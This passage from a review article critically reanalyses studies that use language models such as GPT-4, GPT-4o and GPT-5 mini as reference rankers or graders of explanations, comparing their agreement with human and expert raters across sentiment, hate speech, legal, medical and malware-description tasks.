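| SST-2 | BERT | 152 | 83 | 0.71 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 164 | 74 | 0.77 |
| SNIPS | BERT | 188 | 86 | 0.86 |
| SNIPS | RoBERTa | 194 | 86 | 0.83 |

They took these figures as proof of GPT-4's quality "in the expert role" and used its rankings for the remaining texts. They do not report checking the newsgroup lists.

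*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025), by the first author of the 2024 study, reports a comparison with one researcher on the same numbers of texts as that study. Its four coefficients, 0.710, 0.772, 0.856 and 0.830, round to those in the table. The two papers almost certainly report the same comparison, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The agreement is far too high to be chance, since random rankings of this many short texts would usually give an average correlation within about 0.04 of zero. But two judges who agree only on which two of seven words rank last, and in which order, already reach 0.64 on average, and the SST-2 figures are not much higher.

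The published examples suggest that two rankings can also agree without much judgement, because both leave many words in sentence order. For "something the true film buff will enjoy", GPT-4 put "enjoy" and "true" first and "the" last, and left the other four words in the order of the sentence. For the request "find an album called just call me stupid", its ranking is so close to sentence order that moving "an" to the end of the request gives a rho of 0.98 with GPT-4's ranking. Lu prints one ranking on which GPT-4 and the researcher agreed completely, for "most new movies have a bright sheen". Both put "bright" and "sheen" first and "a" last, and left the other four words in sentence order.

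Both raters probably left words they had no opinion about in sentence order, since it is hard to see why "most" should make a review more positive than "new" does. Two judges who agreed on the first two words and the last, but ordered the middle four at random, would have an average rho of 0.82. If both kept the middle four in sentence order, rho would be 1. A few examples can't show how common this habit was, but anyone with the rankings could test for it by checking how well they match a simple rule that keeps sentence order and moves articles to the end.

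With only one rater, it is also unclear how closely two experts would agree. GPT-4's correlation of 0.71 would be poor if a second researcher's rankings had correlated with the first's at 0.90, but better than a colleague's if they had correlated at 0.60. Neither paper states whether the researcher ranked the words before seeing GPT-4's answers. People's agreement about which words justify a label varies widely between datasets. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for three annotators of English hate speech and 0.62 for two experts who annotated offensive Portuguese comments. These figures measure agreement on whether words are relevant, so they can't be compared directly with a rho, but they show why one person's choices are a weak standard.

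The researcher was an expert in language technology, and the texts were film reviews and requests to a voice assistant, which any fluent reader can judge. The comparison supports using GPT-4 in place of this researcher on such texts, but it does not show whether GPT-4 could stand in for doctors or lawyers.

### Overlap among the top words

Lu and Ma used GPT-4's word ranking as the reference and found that all six explainers' rankings correlated only weakly with it. When they compared only the top four words, Shapley values and LIME shared over 60 per cent of them with GPT-4 on SST-2 and SNIPS. They called this overlap significant, and it is their main evidence that faithful explanations can also be plausible.

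The texts were so short that much of this overlap would occur by chance. If two judges each pick k of n words at random, each word one picks has a k/n chance of being among the other's picks, so the expected overlap is k/n. For four words from texts that average 7.4 to 8.9 words, that is 45 to 54 per cent. Corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa, an overlap of 60 per cent is only 0.12 to 0.27. Two judges who ruled out the same two words of seven and chose four of the other five at random would share 80 per cent of their picks on average.

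Overlap is more informative when k is small. Lu reports that the researcher's top words and those of four Shapley-based explainers overlapped by 45 to 65 per cent when k was a small percentage of the text. Two random selections of a fifth of the words would overlap by about 20 per cent, so these explainers often found the words that a person considered most important. The low rank correlations come largely from the rest of the list, where most words have little influence and their order is close to arbitrary.

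A newer model, GPT-5.4, had similar trouble further down the list. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), it ranked all the available features in 40 samples from each of two tasks, and the researchers then altered each feature to estimate how necessary it was to the output. In the first task, on an adviser's recommendations, average necessity fell from 0.36 at rank three to 0.21 at rank four, but in 55 per cent of responses a feature ranked below the top three was more necessary than at least one in the top three. In the second task, average necessity rose from 0.20 at rank three to 0.67 at rank four. The model therefore can't reliably produce a reference that ranks every word.

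### Why GPT-4's rankings passed the deletion tests

Lu and Ma also tested GPT-4's rankings for faithfulness, as if GPT-4 were a seventh explainer. They replaced words with padding, a blank symbol, and measured the change in the classifier's probability for its original label. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in probability when the top-ranked words are removed, and should be high. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those words are kept, and should be low. Log-odds, their third measure, averages the logarithm of the probability after removal divided by the probability before. The comprehensiveness scores for the newsgroup messages were:

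| Source of the ranking | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Raw attention | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Input × gradient | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.12 |

GPT-4 beat four methods that had access to the classifier's internals, although it had only the text and the label. It also did about as well as LIME on SST-2, and moderately well on SNIPS.

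The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 and the classifiers had learned the same facts about English. A classifier that gets 90 per cent of film reviews right must usually rely on words such as "enjoy", and anyone who reads the review would pick those words too. If so, GPT-4's ranking is accurate because the classifier relies on the words a reader would pick. The ranking would be wrong for the classifiers described earlier that had learned to rely on "7 / 10" and ignore the rest of the review, and faithful explanations are most useful for classifiers like those.

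The test itself may also favour sensible rankings, because removing the content words from a short text leaves almost nothing to classify. The probability should then fall whichever words the classifier relied on most. The remaining fragments are also unlike the text the classifier learned from. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to methods that delete words because a classifier's output on such fragments is unreliable.

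People who know nothing about a model's workings can also pass such tests. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) masked words that human annotators had chosen without access to the language models being tested, and found that the models became much less likely to give the right answer. Part of the steep initial drop came from the order of masking, because they searched for the chosen words whose removal hurt the model most and masked those first.

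Lu found that neither GPT-4's rankings nor the researcher's did better than the explainers on the deletion tests. This doesn't contradict the 2024 study, because all four explainers in Lu's paper use Shapley values, which beat GPT-4 in that study too. Both papers are consistent with GPT-4 guessing well but doing worse than a method that experiments thoroughly on the classifier.

### Whether GPT-4 and the researcher prefer the same explainers

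Most people use a reference ranking to find out which explainer is better. Lu scores four explainers against both GPT-4's ranking and a person's, so readers can see whether the two give the same answer.

The four are versions of the Shapley method that differ in how they fill the gap when they leave a word out. The random version inserts words from other texts, and the conditional version uses a language model to suggest words that fit. Either replacement can distort the result. BERT gives "plot is fun but vague" a 71 per cent probability of being negative, and "script is fun but vague" 82 per cent. Compared with "script", "plot" seems to count against the negative label. Lu's two reweighted versions therefore give less weight to replacements that point clearly to one label. The weight is

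H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ / log₂ L

where pⱼ is the probability of label j given the replacement and L is the number of labels. It is 1 when the replacement leaves all labels equally likely and 0 when it makes one label certain. The average rho between each version's rankings for BERT and the two references was:

| Version | SST-2, GPT-4 | SST-2, researcher | SNIPS, GPT-4 | SNIPS, researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
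| Random | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.175 | 0.129 |
| Conditional | 0.071 | 0.115 | 0.213 | 0.165 |
| Random, reweighted | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Conditional, reweighted | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.095 |

The four explainers form six pairs. On each dataset, GPT-4 and the researcher order one pair differently, so tau between their orderings is 0.67. This is encouraging but weak evidence of agreement, since a random ordering would have a one-in-six chance of matching the researcher's at least as closely.

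The chance error of each average is about 0.04, so the conditional version's 0.071 on SST-2 is barely distinguishable from no correlation, while the reweighted random version's 0.231 is clearly distinguishable. Reweighting improved the random version's correlation on SST-2 by 0.145 with GPT-4's ranking and by 0.132 with the researcher's. In the two pairs where the order depends on which ranking is used, the versions differ by only 0.003 to 0.018, too little to order them reliably with either ranking.

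The RoBERTa results show how this can affect a paper's conclusion. On SNIPS, GPT-4 and the researcher again order one pair differently, this time the top two. On SST-2 they order two pairs differently, which lowers tau to 0.33. Reweighting raises the conditional version's rho with GPT-4 from 0.142 to 0.203 but lowers its rho with the researcher from 0.173 to 0.137. Lu could have reported an improvement here if GPT-4 had been the only reference, or a loss if the researcher had been. Both changes are about the size of the chance error, so neither conclusion would be safe without many more texts.

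### Later comparisons of model-written and human-written rationales

Later studies mostly compare rationales, the words a person or model marks as the reasons for a label. Brandl and Eberle asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and then pick the words that supported their answers. On English film reviews, Cohen's kappa between the models' words and the combined choices of human annotators was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

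Agreement was lower on harder texts. One task was to find evidence of forced labour in news articles averaging 945 tokens (words or parts of words). Kappa was 0.27 to 0.41 for physical and sexual violence, which has obvious keywords, and 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, which often has to be inferred. On claims about climate change it was 0.12 to 0.24, compared with an average of 0.36 between pairs of human annotators. The models were compared with the annotators' average, and a person compared in the same way would probably have scored higher than 0.36. GPT-4's good results on seven-word film reviews are therefore a poor guide to longer documents, although these open models were also much weaker than today's best.

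The language of the text also matters. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) collected human rationales for hate speech in English, Hindi and Telugu. Three annotators marked each text, and their overall kappa was 0.81 to 0.85 after further training. One Hindi comment told people who felt offended to go ahead and comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral all marked the word for "dogs" but missed the expressions for taking offence and barking, which are also insulting in Hindi.

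Rehman and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that people also marked (precision) with the share of people's words that the model found (recall). GPT-4o scored 0.46 in English and 0.39 in both Hindi and Telugu. LIME, applied to an ordinary multilingual classifier, scored 0.39 in English, 0.31 in Hindi and 0.51 in Telugu. So in Telugu, GPT-4o matched the human rationales less closely than LIME, an explainer it might be used to judge. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GPT-4o, because it also had to classify the comments and was right on only 65 per cent of them in Telugu and 55 per cent in Hindi. In Lu and Ma's design, the model is given the label.

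*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) reports a more favourable result on a task that requires expertise, assigning diagnosis codes to medical records. Rationales written by language models matched human annotations better than medical terms that software had linked to the codes, and far better than rationales taken from the coding models themselves. Gemini 2 Flash did best. This supports using a language model as the best available automatic source of rationales, but it does not show that the model agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other.

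Some researchers use model-written rationales as training data. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a small network to use BERT's attention weights to predict which words people would mark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training rationales for film reviews and for CoLA, a collection of sentences that test grammar. Compared with small sets of human annotations, Claude's rationales had an F1 of 0.69 for film reviews and 0.81 for CoLA, while GPT-3.5's had an F1 of 0.37 for CoLA. How well model-written rationales match human ones can therefore depend heavily on the model.

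Model-written rationales also affected how Mihaila scored the competing explainers. Each explainer's top K words counted as its answer, with K set to the average rationale length in the training data. For CoLA, where Claude had written the training rationales, K was 15, which covered almost every word in most sentences. The 12 competing methods found 88 to 100 per cent of the words that people had marked, but only about one in five of the words they selected was correct. Their F1 scores were all between 0.32 and 0.36, while Mihaila's network, which did not have to select a fixed number of words, scored 0.47. Much of its lead on CoLA may come from the choice of K.

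It is also unclear how independent the human rationales in this study were. Mihaila, and Mihaila and colleagues, both write in the main text that two people annotated the film reviews and CoLA sentences independently. In their appendices, they instead describe two people verifying rationales that a language model had written, but they give the same alphas, 0.84 for film reviews and 0.64 for CoLA. People who correct a draft tend to keep much of it. If the appendices are right, these alphas overstate how much the annotators would have agreed unaided, and the test partly measures agreement with the language model.

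Researchers still use reference rankings written by language models without checking them against human judgement. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) built an explainer that identifies which sentences of a prompt led a language model to write a given sentence. Five language models supplied the reference scores. Rezaee and colleagues consider them competent proxies because they generate text in the same way as the model being explained, but this similarity is also a reason to suspect circularity.

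One of their tests allows a rough check on the references. Llama 3.1 wrote short biographies from lists of facts, so matching the wording of the facts to the finished sentences shows roughly which facts each sentence used, though it misses paraphrases. The fact Gemini 2.5 Flash rated most important was among the best matches 62 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Mistral, 32 per cent for Llama and 25 per cent for Gemma. The explainer under test reached 71 per cent. Llama and Gemma agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time on the same measure despite their low scores, so their agreement is poor evidence that either had found the right fact.

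## Studies in which a model scores explanations alongside people

Other studies test a model as a scorer by comparing its grades with those people give the same explanations. The results range from near-expert agreement to almost none, and much of the difference comes from the choice of raters, rubric and explanations.

### Trained students and crowdworkers

Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, made an early comparison of people's scores with those of gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. They took 100 explanations from each of three collections. The e-SNLI explanations say why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another, the LIAR-PLUS ones justify verdicts on possibly false claims, and the Latent Hatred ones say why a post is implicitly hateful. People wrote all the explanations, so the results could not be biased towards the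 model's own writing. Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and for clarity.

Huang and colleagues first hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 98 per cent approval rate, but Krippendorff's alpha between them was only 0.14. The researchers then trained graduate students with examples of poor, moderate and good explanations, and kept those who answered at least nine of ten test questions correctly. Three students rated each explanation, and their alpha was 0.72. The students' ratings took 30 hours and cost $450, while the model's took two hours and cost $2.

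The students' figure of 0.72 is probably higher than the agreement between equally capable readers without shared training, because Huang and colleagues had selected people who gave the expected answers and taught them a common standard.

Across the three collections and two qualities, Spearman's rho between the model and the students' average ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, and Pearson's r from 0.64 to 0.89. If alpha roughly equals the correlation between two students, the formula for the human ceiling predicts that a fourth student's scores would correlate with that average at 0.76 to 0.82. The model's performance therefore ranged from clearly worse than another student's to about as good. It was weaker on clarity than on informativeness, and weaker on hate speech than on the other two collections. Many of the hate-speech explanations had scores between 4 and 7, which left less variation to rank.

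In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings on a much larger scale, for 3,500 explanations that justify answers to multiple-choice questions testing common sense. They screened crowdworkers with a test and trial rounds until 28 remained, and five of these rated each explanation on eight qualities. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rho of 0.72 with the majority rating, the highest of the four main models. For each quality, the highest rho that any model reached was 0.93 for whether an explanation shows the difference between the possible answers (being "contrastive"), 0.84 for which answer it supports, only 0.54 for whether it contains unnecessary information, and between 0.62 and 0.76 for the rest.

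These correlations pool explanations from eight sources of very unequal quality. In three of the sources, at least 95 per cent of the explanations were contrastive by majority vote, and in the other five at most 2 per cent were. Scoring by source alone, with the same label for every explanation from a source, would give a correlation of about 0.95, slightly higher than the best language model's. For the overall rating of one to five stars, the same method would give about 0.69. The language models were not given the sources, but the sources differ in ways that any reader would notice. High pooled correlations are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell good explanations from bad ones within a single source.

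### Replacing a human rater or adding a model

Brassard and colleagues also replaced one of the five human raters with a model and recalculated alpha. Alpha stayed the same or rose on most qualities with the larger models, and they concluded that these models' ratings fall within the normal variation between people.

This test is lenient because five raters form ten pairs, and replacing one rater with the model changes only four of them. Suppose agreement is 0.50 between two people and 0.40 between a person and the model. Alpha for the mixed group would then be about 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.46, a small drop even though the model agrees with people noticeably less than they agree with each other.

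Brassard and colleagues next tested whether adding a model helps when few people are available. They correlated the majority vote of a smaller panel with the majority vote of all five people. Adding a model to a panel of two people raised rho by about 0.02, to 0.83, whereas a panel of three people reached 0.89. Adding a model to the panel of three lowered rho slightly. They recommend using models during development and for filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

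However, the comparison between a third person and a model favours the person, because the reference is made up of five votes that include the third person's but not the model's. Comparing each small panel with people who weren't on it would be fairer. The gap between 0.83 and 0.89 would probably shrink, though nobody can tell from the published figures whether it would disappear.

### How the rating scale changes the result

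Huang and colleagues converted the seven-point ratings into two levels (low and high) and also into three (low, moderate and high), and measured how often the model chose the same level as the students. They report F1, averaged over the levels with more weight for the more common ones, for the model and for a baseline that always chooses the most common level. Each cell below gives the model's score, then the baseline's.

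| Collection and quality | Two levels | Three levels | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, informativeness | 0.88, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.30 | 0.36, 0.10 |
| e-SNLI, clarity | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.77, 0.43 | 0.51, 0.16 |
| LIAR-PLUS, informativeness | 0.97, 0.88 | 0.84, 0.77 | 0.53, 0.32 |
| LIAR-PLUS, clarity | 1.00, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.84 | 0.58, 0.50 |
| Latent Hatred, informativeness | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.87, 0.74 | 0.58, 0.28 |
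| Latent Hatred, clarity | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.81, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.23 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people better on coarse scales, but a coarse scale makes agreement easier to reach without making the model a better judge. The baseline also scores higher on coarse scales, because most explanations were good and "high" was usually the right answer. On hate speech with two levels, the model did no better than a judge that answers "high" every time. In four of the six rows, the model's lead over the baseline is larger with seven levels than with two.

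The measure also affects which collection looks hardest. The model did worst on e-SNLI when scored by F1 with two or three levels, but e-SNLI was one of the collections where it did well by correlation. The low baselines show that e-SNLI had a more even mix of good and poor explanations, which makes the right level harder to guess but gives the model more variation to rank.

Comparing explanations in pairs is often easier than scoring them one at a time. Huang and colleagues therefore showed pairs to the model and to the same students, asked which explanation was more informative or clearer, and checked the answers against the original ratings. The students' results serve as a human benchmark for the model's. The students' F1 was 4.6 percentage points higher on average than the model's for informativeness, but 3.1 points lower for clarity.

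Both usually did better when the original ratings were further apart. But for informativeness in e-SNLI and Latent Hatred, the model's F1 was still below 0.40 when the two explanations differed by three points out of seven, and competing explainers can differ by much less.

### GPT-4o and two security practitioners

The most favourable comparison with domain experts comes from software security. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, built a system that looks for malicious code in Python packages. A neural network classifies the package, and an explainer identifies the parts that most influenced the classification. A language model then reads those parts, decides whether the package is malicious and describes what the code does.

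GPT-4o grades each description from 1 to 5 on four qualities. *Threat generalisation* is how well the description connects details of the code to a known attack tactic, such as stealing data. *Path traceability* is how clearly it reconstructs the steps of the attack in order. *Evidence groundedness* is how closely it ties its claims to specific pieces of code. *Factual alignment* is how well it matches a summary of the same package from the security company Snyk's database. The prompt defines most of the scores. For path traceability, for example, a 3 means the description gives the main stages but leaves gaps between them.

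To check GPT-4o's scores, two security practitioners independently scored 200 randomly chosen descriptions on the same four qualities. The table gives the rho between the two practitioners, the correlation the formula predicts between a third practitioner and the average of the first two, and the rho between GPT-4o and that average.

| Quality | Between the two practitioners | Expected for a third practitioner | GPT-4o |
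|---|---|---|---|
| Threat generalisation | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Path traceability | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Evidence groundedness | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Factual alignment | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Gao and colleagues compare GPT-4o's figures with those between the two practitioners, and GPT-4o does at least as well on all four qualities. Against the human ceiling, it does better than a third practitioner on threat generalisation and path traceability but worse on evidence groundedness and factual alignment. The first two qualities concern how the description presents the attack, and the other two concern whether the evidence and facts support it. The shortfalls are small and could be due to chance.

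Gao and colleagues regard factual alignment as the safest of the four scores because it relies on summaries that experts have checked. But GPT-4o still judges whether a description matches the summary, and its judgements agreed least with the practitioners' on factual alignment.

The prompt also limits what GPT-4o can judge, because it contains the description and Snyk's summary but not the code. GPT-4o can check whether a description mentions functions and variables, but not whether the package contains them. A description with an invented but convincing function call could score well for evidence. Snyk's summary was also in the prompt while GPT-4o graded the first three qualities, although the instructions were to ignore it for those.

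The sample size is in doubt. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. With 200 independent items, a rho of 0.63 would have a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Gao and colleagues report 4 × 10⁻⁸, which would fit about 60 items. Their other p-values would fit roughly 30 to 75 items, and Gao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. With 60 items, the 95 per cent interval around GPT-4o's 0.76 for evidence would run from about 0.62 to 0.85, which is too wide to show whether GPT-4o was better or worse than a third practitioner.

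Very poor descriptions may also have raised the correlations. Gao and colleagues compared systems whose average quality scores ranged from 0.21 for Llama 2 to 3.21 for their own system with GPT-4o. They automatically gave a zero on every quality to any system that called a malicious package benign. If the 200 descriptions came from all these systems, much of the agreement could reflect how easy it is to tell useless descriptions from competent ones.

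The top two systems scored much closer together. Gao and colleagues' system with GPT-4o averaged 3.21, and GPT-4o alone averaged 3.05. On the smallest packages the order reversed: their system scored 3.37 and GPT-4o alone scored 3.58. As with the search systems at TREC, a high overall correlation does not show that the judge can correctly rank systems this close.

GPT-4o had also written many of the descriptions it graded, including those from the two highest-scoring systems, so its scores may reflect self-preference. This could be tested by checking whether GPT-4o scored its own descriptions higher, relative to the practitioners' scores, than it scored descriptions by other models. Gao and colleagues report only the overall correlations, which are not enough to make this comparison.

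### A lawyer and three open models

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, the study of European Court of Human Rights cases, reports much lower agreement. Two explainers highlighted the text behind a classifier's predictions of whether the court would find a violation. For comparison, a legal expert marked the important passages in the same ten cases.

A second legal expert, Expert B, read only the highlighted text in 30 documents, one for each of the ten cases from each of the three sources. Expert B judged whether the highlights supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. The highlights met neither criterion in nine of the ten documents from one explainer and seven of the ten from the other. Many were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an".

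Three language models then gave verdicts on the same documents. The highest agreement was between Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Expert B on sufficiency, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be almost nothing or quite strong. Across all models and prompts, kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.40 for sufficiency and from −0.23 to 0.29 for support, with most support values below 0.2. The researchers conclude that open models are not yet reliable enough to judge explanations in law.

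Only one lawyer gave verdicts on the 30 documents, so it is hard to say how far below an expert these models were. In a training round on other cases, several legal experts judged whether individual highlights supported the outcome. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for one explainer and 0.53 for the other. That was a different question, but the figures suggest that lawyers would not agree perfectly on these documents either.

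The wording of the question may explain part of the disagreement about support. Expert B was instructed to judge whether the highlights supported the existence of a violation, while the models were instructed to judge whether the highlights supported the claim that the relevant article of the human rights convention applied to the case. An article can apply to a case in which the state has not violated it, so a careful lawyer could answer yes to one question and no to the other. For sufficiency, the two sets of instructions were much closer, and agreement was generally higher. Brassard and colleagues tried several prompts and found that most models matched people best when the prompt copied the human guidelines word for word.

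Giving the models examples of Expert B's work did not reliably help. When the prompt included Expert B's verdicts and comments on four other cases about the same article, Gemma's kappa for sufficiency rose from −0.03 to 0.20, but Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.30. Huang and colleagues also got mixed results when they showed gpt-3.5-turbo the most similar explanation from their collection, along with its human scores. On the seven-point scale, the model's typical error increased for all three collections and both qualities, but in pairwise comparisons its results improved for LIAR-PLUS.

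The examples made the models agree more with each other. When the researchers also polished the wording of Expert B's comments, kappa between Mixtral and Gemma on sufficiency rose from 0.19 without examples to 0.87. Their agreement with Expert B in the same test was only 0.19 and 0.21.

A model can reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, one explainer highlighted 25 fragments of text, and all three models agreed with Expert B that the fragments did not support a violation. Expert B called them random words. Gemma, when prompted without examples, described them as an account of a property dispute and eviction, and rejected them on the grounds that this account showed no interference with private or family life. If Gemma pieced together a similar account from fragments that suggested a violation, it could accept an explanation that an expert would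 find meaningless.

The contrast with the security study does not show that legal explanations are harder for a model to judge than security ones. GPT-4o is a stronger model than the three in the legal study, and it had a reference summary and a detailed five-point rubric instead of a yes-or-no question. The legal study used open models so that others could reproduce its work, and all three date from 2023 or 2024. Much better open models are now available, but nobody has reported how well they agree with Expert B.

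### Telling the model that it is an expert

Researchers often begin the prompt by assigning the model a profession. Gao and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4o that it was a senior cybersecurity analyst. Such an instruction may change how a model answers, but researchers still have to compare its scores with those of real experts to know whether they match.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, gave the scoring model an expert role but made no such comparison. They trained a small language model to predict how people choose between gambles, such as $27 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of $92 and otherwise $25. The model writes out its reasoning before it predicts, and Zhu and colleagues treat that reasoning as an explanation of human behaviour. They told GPT-4.1 that it was an expert in judgement and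 decision-making and asked it to score each answer from 0 to 100. The prompt did not define good reasoning or say what any of the scores meant.

GPT-4.1's scores rose slightly early in training, levelled off and then fell a little. Zhu and colleagues infer that the quality of the reasoning had largely stopped improving after the first pass through the training data. The same pattern would appear if the reasoning kept improving in ways that GPT-4.1's scores did not reflect, and without expert scores for the same answers there is no way to tell which happened.

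In a separate study, twenty volunteers, half of them from psychology or cognitive science, each compared ten pairs of explanations from the model before and after training. They preferred the later version 61.5 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 51 to 72 per cent. This can't validate GPT-4.1's scores, because the volunteers chose between two explanations with the predictions removed, while GPT-4.1 scored one answer at a time with the prediction included. Asking GPT-4.1 to judge the same pairs would have allowed a direct comparison with little extra work.

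In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment without a judge. They gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning and asked it to predict people's choices. Its mean squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.021, which is better evidence that the reasoning contains useful information than either set of opinions.

### Which qualities a model scores as people do

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's scores with people's on nine qualities of explanations. Four language models that accept images learned new categories from a few examples, then classified a further image and explained their answer. The images showed flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. The explanations came in four formats, from a short free-text reason to statements in formal logic. GPT-5 mini graded them from 1 to 5.

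Three researchers graded a sample of 192 explanations with the same rubric, and two of them graded each explanation. They drew equal numbers from every combination of format, model and image collection, and included at least one wrong classification from each combination that had any. The table compares GPT-5 mini's scores with the average of the two researchers' scores.

| Quality | Rho | Average difference in points |
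|---|---|---|
| Mentions all the important features of the image | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Follows the required format | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Picks out features that separate the categories | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Is logically coherent | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Is specific | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Is concise | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Makes no false claims about the image | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Counts features correctly | 0.23 | 0.87 |

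Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues treat a rho of 0.60 as substantial agreement, and the judge reaches this threshold on six of the nine qualities. They take the threshold from a well-known scale for agreement on categorical labels, which is a different quantity from rank correlation. They don't report how closely the researchers agreed with each other, so the judge's correlations can't be compared with human agreement on any quality. The most important quality for the paper's conclusions is whether an explanation picks out features that separate the categories. The judge's rho for this quality is 0.66, which a third researcher would be expected to reach if the first two correlated at about 0.58. If the first two agreed more closely than that, the judge did worse than a third researcher would be expected to do.

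The mixture of formats may explain some of the higher correlations. Across the full set of explanations, GPT-5 mini gave formal logic an average of about 3.0 for both following the required format and coherence, while the other formats averaged between 4.4 and 4.9. Formal logic made up a quarter of the human-graded sample, so a judge could correlate well with people on these two qualities by giving that format low scores and scoring the rest almost at random. Calculating the correlations separately for each format would show whether this happened.

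For conciseness, nearly every explanation scored close to 5, so the judge and the researchers differed by only 0.20 points on average, but the scores varied too little to rank the explanations. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues add their own measure, which gives full credit for an identical score and three-quarters credit for a score one point away. Conciseness has the highest result on this measure, 0.92, but a judge that always answered 5 would do almost as well, because nearly all the scores are 4 or 5.

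Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues give the same reason, rather than an unreliable judge, for the low correlation on false claims. This is less convincing because, although false claims are rare in their data, finding them is the main purpose of such a score. GPT-5 mini also had less information than the researchers, who could open the example images from which the models had learned the categories. When a second judge, a Qwen model, scored the same explanations with and without those images, the rho between its two sets of scores for false claims was only 0.43. The missing images therefore probably caused some of the disagreement.

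The researchers found the rubric for counting features difficult to apply consistently, and GPT-5 mini and Qwen correlated at only 0.17 on it. A low correlation with people can mean that the question is badly defined, in which case a better model would not help.

Models tend to do best on qualities that a reader can judge from the explanation itself, such as whether it contrasts the possible answers (0.93 in Brassard and colleagues' study), sets out the steps of an attack (0.88 in Gao and colleagues') or is easy to understand (0.73 here). They tend to do worse when the rater must check the explanation against something else, such as a program, an image or the facts of a case. One exception is unnecessary information, which is visible in the text. No model in Brassard and colleagues' study got above 0.54 on it, perhaps because people differ about how much is too much. Another is that GPT-5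 mini did well at judging whether an explanation covered the important features of an image, which required looking at the image.

Agreement was also higher when the explanations varied widely in quality and when the human raters agreed with each other. It was lower when the model and the people answered different questions. None of these studies varied one condition while holding the others constant, so the size of each effect is unknown.

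Expertise alone does not explain the differences either. GPT-4o's correlations with the security practitioners, 0.73 to 0.88, were as high as most of those with students and crowdworkers. But no study in this group had lay people and experts grade the same explanations, so these correlations cannot show whether a model agrees with experts only on points that any careful reader would notice. A researcher could pay for experts and still not learn whether the model can replace their specialist knowledge.

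## Studies in which models replace the participants of a user study

A user study of explanations usually tests whether people who see one kind of explanation predict the AI system's behaviour better, or trust it more, than people who see another. Some researchers rerun such a study with a language model in place of the participants and check whether they reach the same conclusions. The model doesn't have to match individual scores, as it did in the rating studies.

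### A rerun of a study on counterfactual and causal explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) reran part of an experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023). Participants in that experiment saw an app's decisions with either counterfactual explanations or causal ones, which named what had led to the decision. The app decided whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving in the familiar version, and whether a chemical was safe in the unfamiliar one. Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations, and stated their confidence in their predictions.

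The analysis reached nine conclusions, three each about helpfulness, accuracy and confidence. It tested whether the type of explanation affected each measure, whether familiarity did, and whether the effect of one depended on the other. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues gave the same tasks to seven models, and the best two, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each reproduced six of the nine conclusions. Qwen reproduced all three about accuracy but only three of the six about helpfulness and confidence. All seven models did worst on confidence. Llama 3 8B agreed with people more often than the much larger Llama 3 70B.

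Six out of nine is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second group of people would reproduce the first group's results. If an effect was barely statistically significant and its true size equals the observed size, an identical study with new people would find it significant only about half the time. Six is also the best score among seven models. If coin tosses had decided whether each model matched each conclusion, at least one of the seven would have matched six or more 87 per cent of the time. The matches were not spread at random, since the models did best on accuracy, but a researcher who had to choose a model in advance should expect fewer than six.

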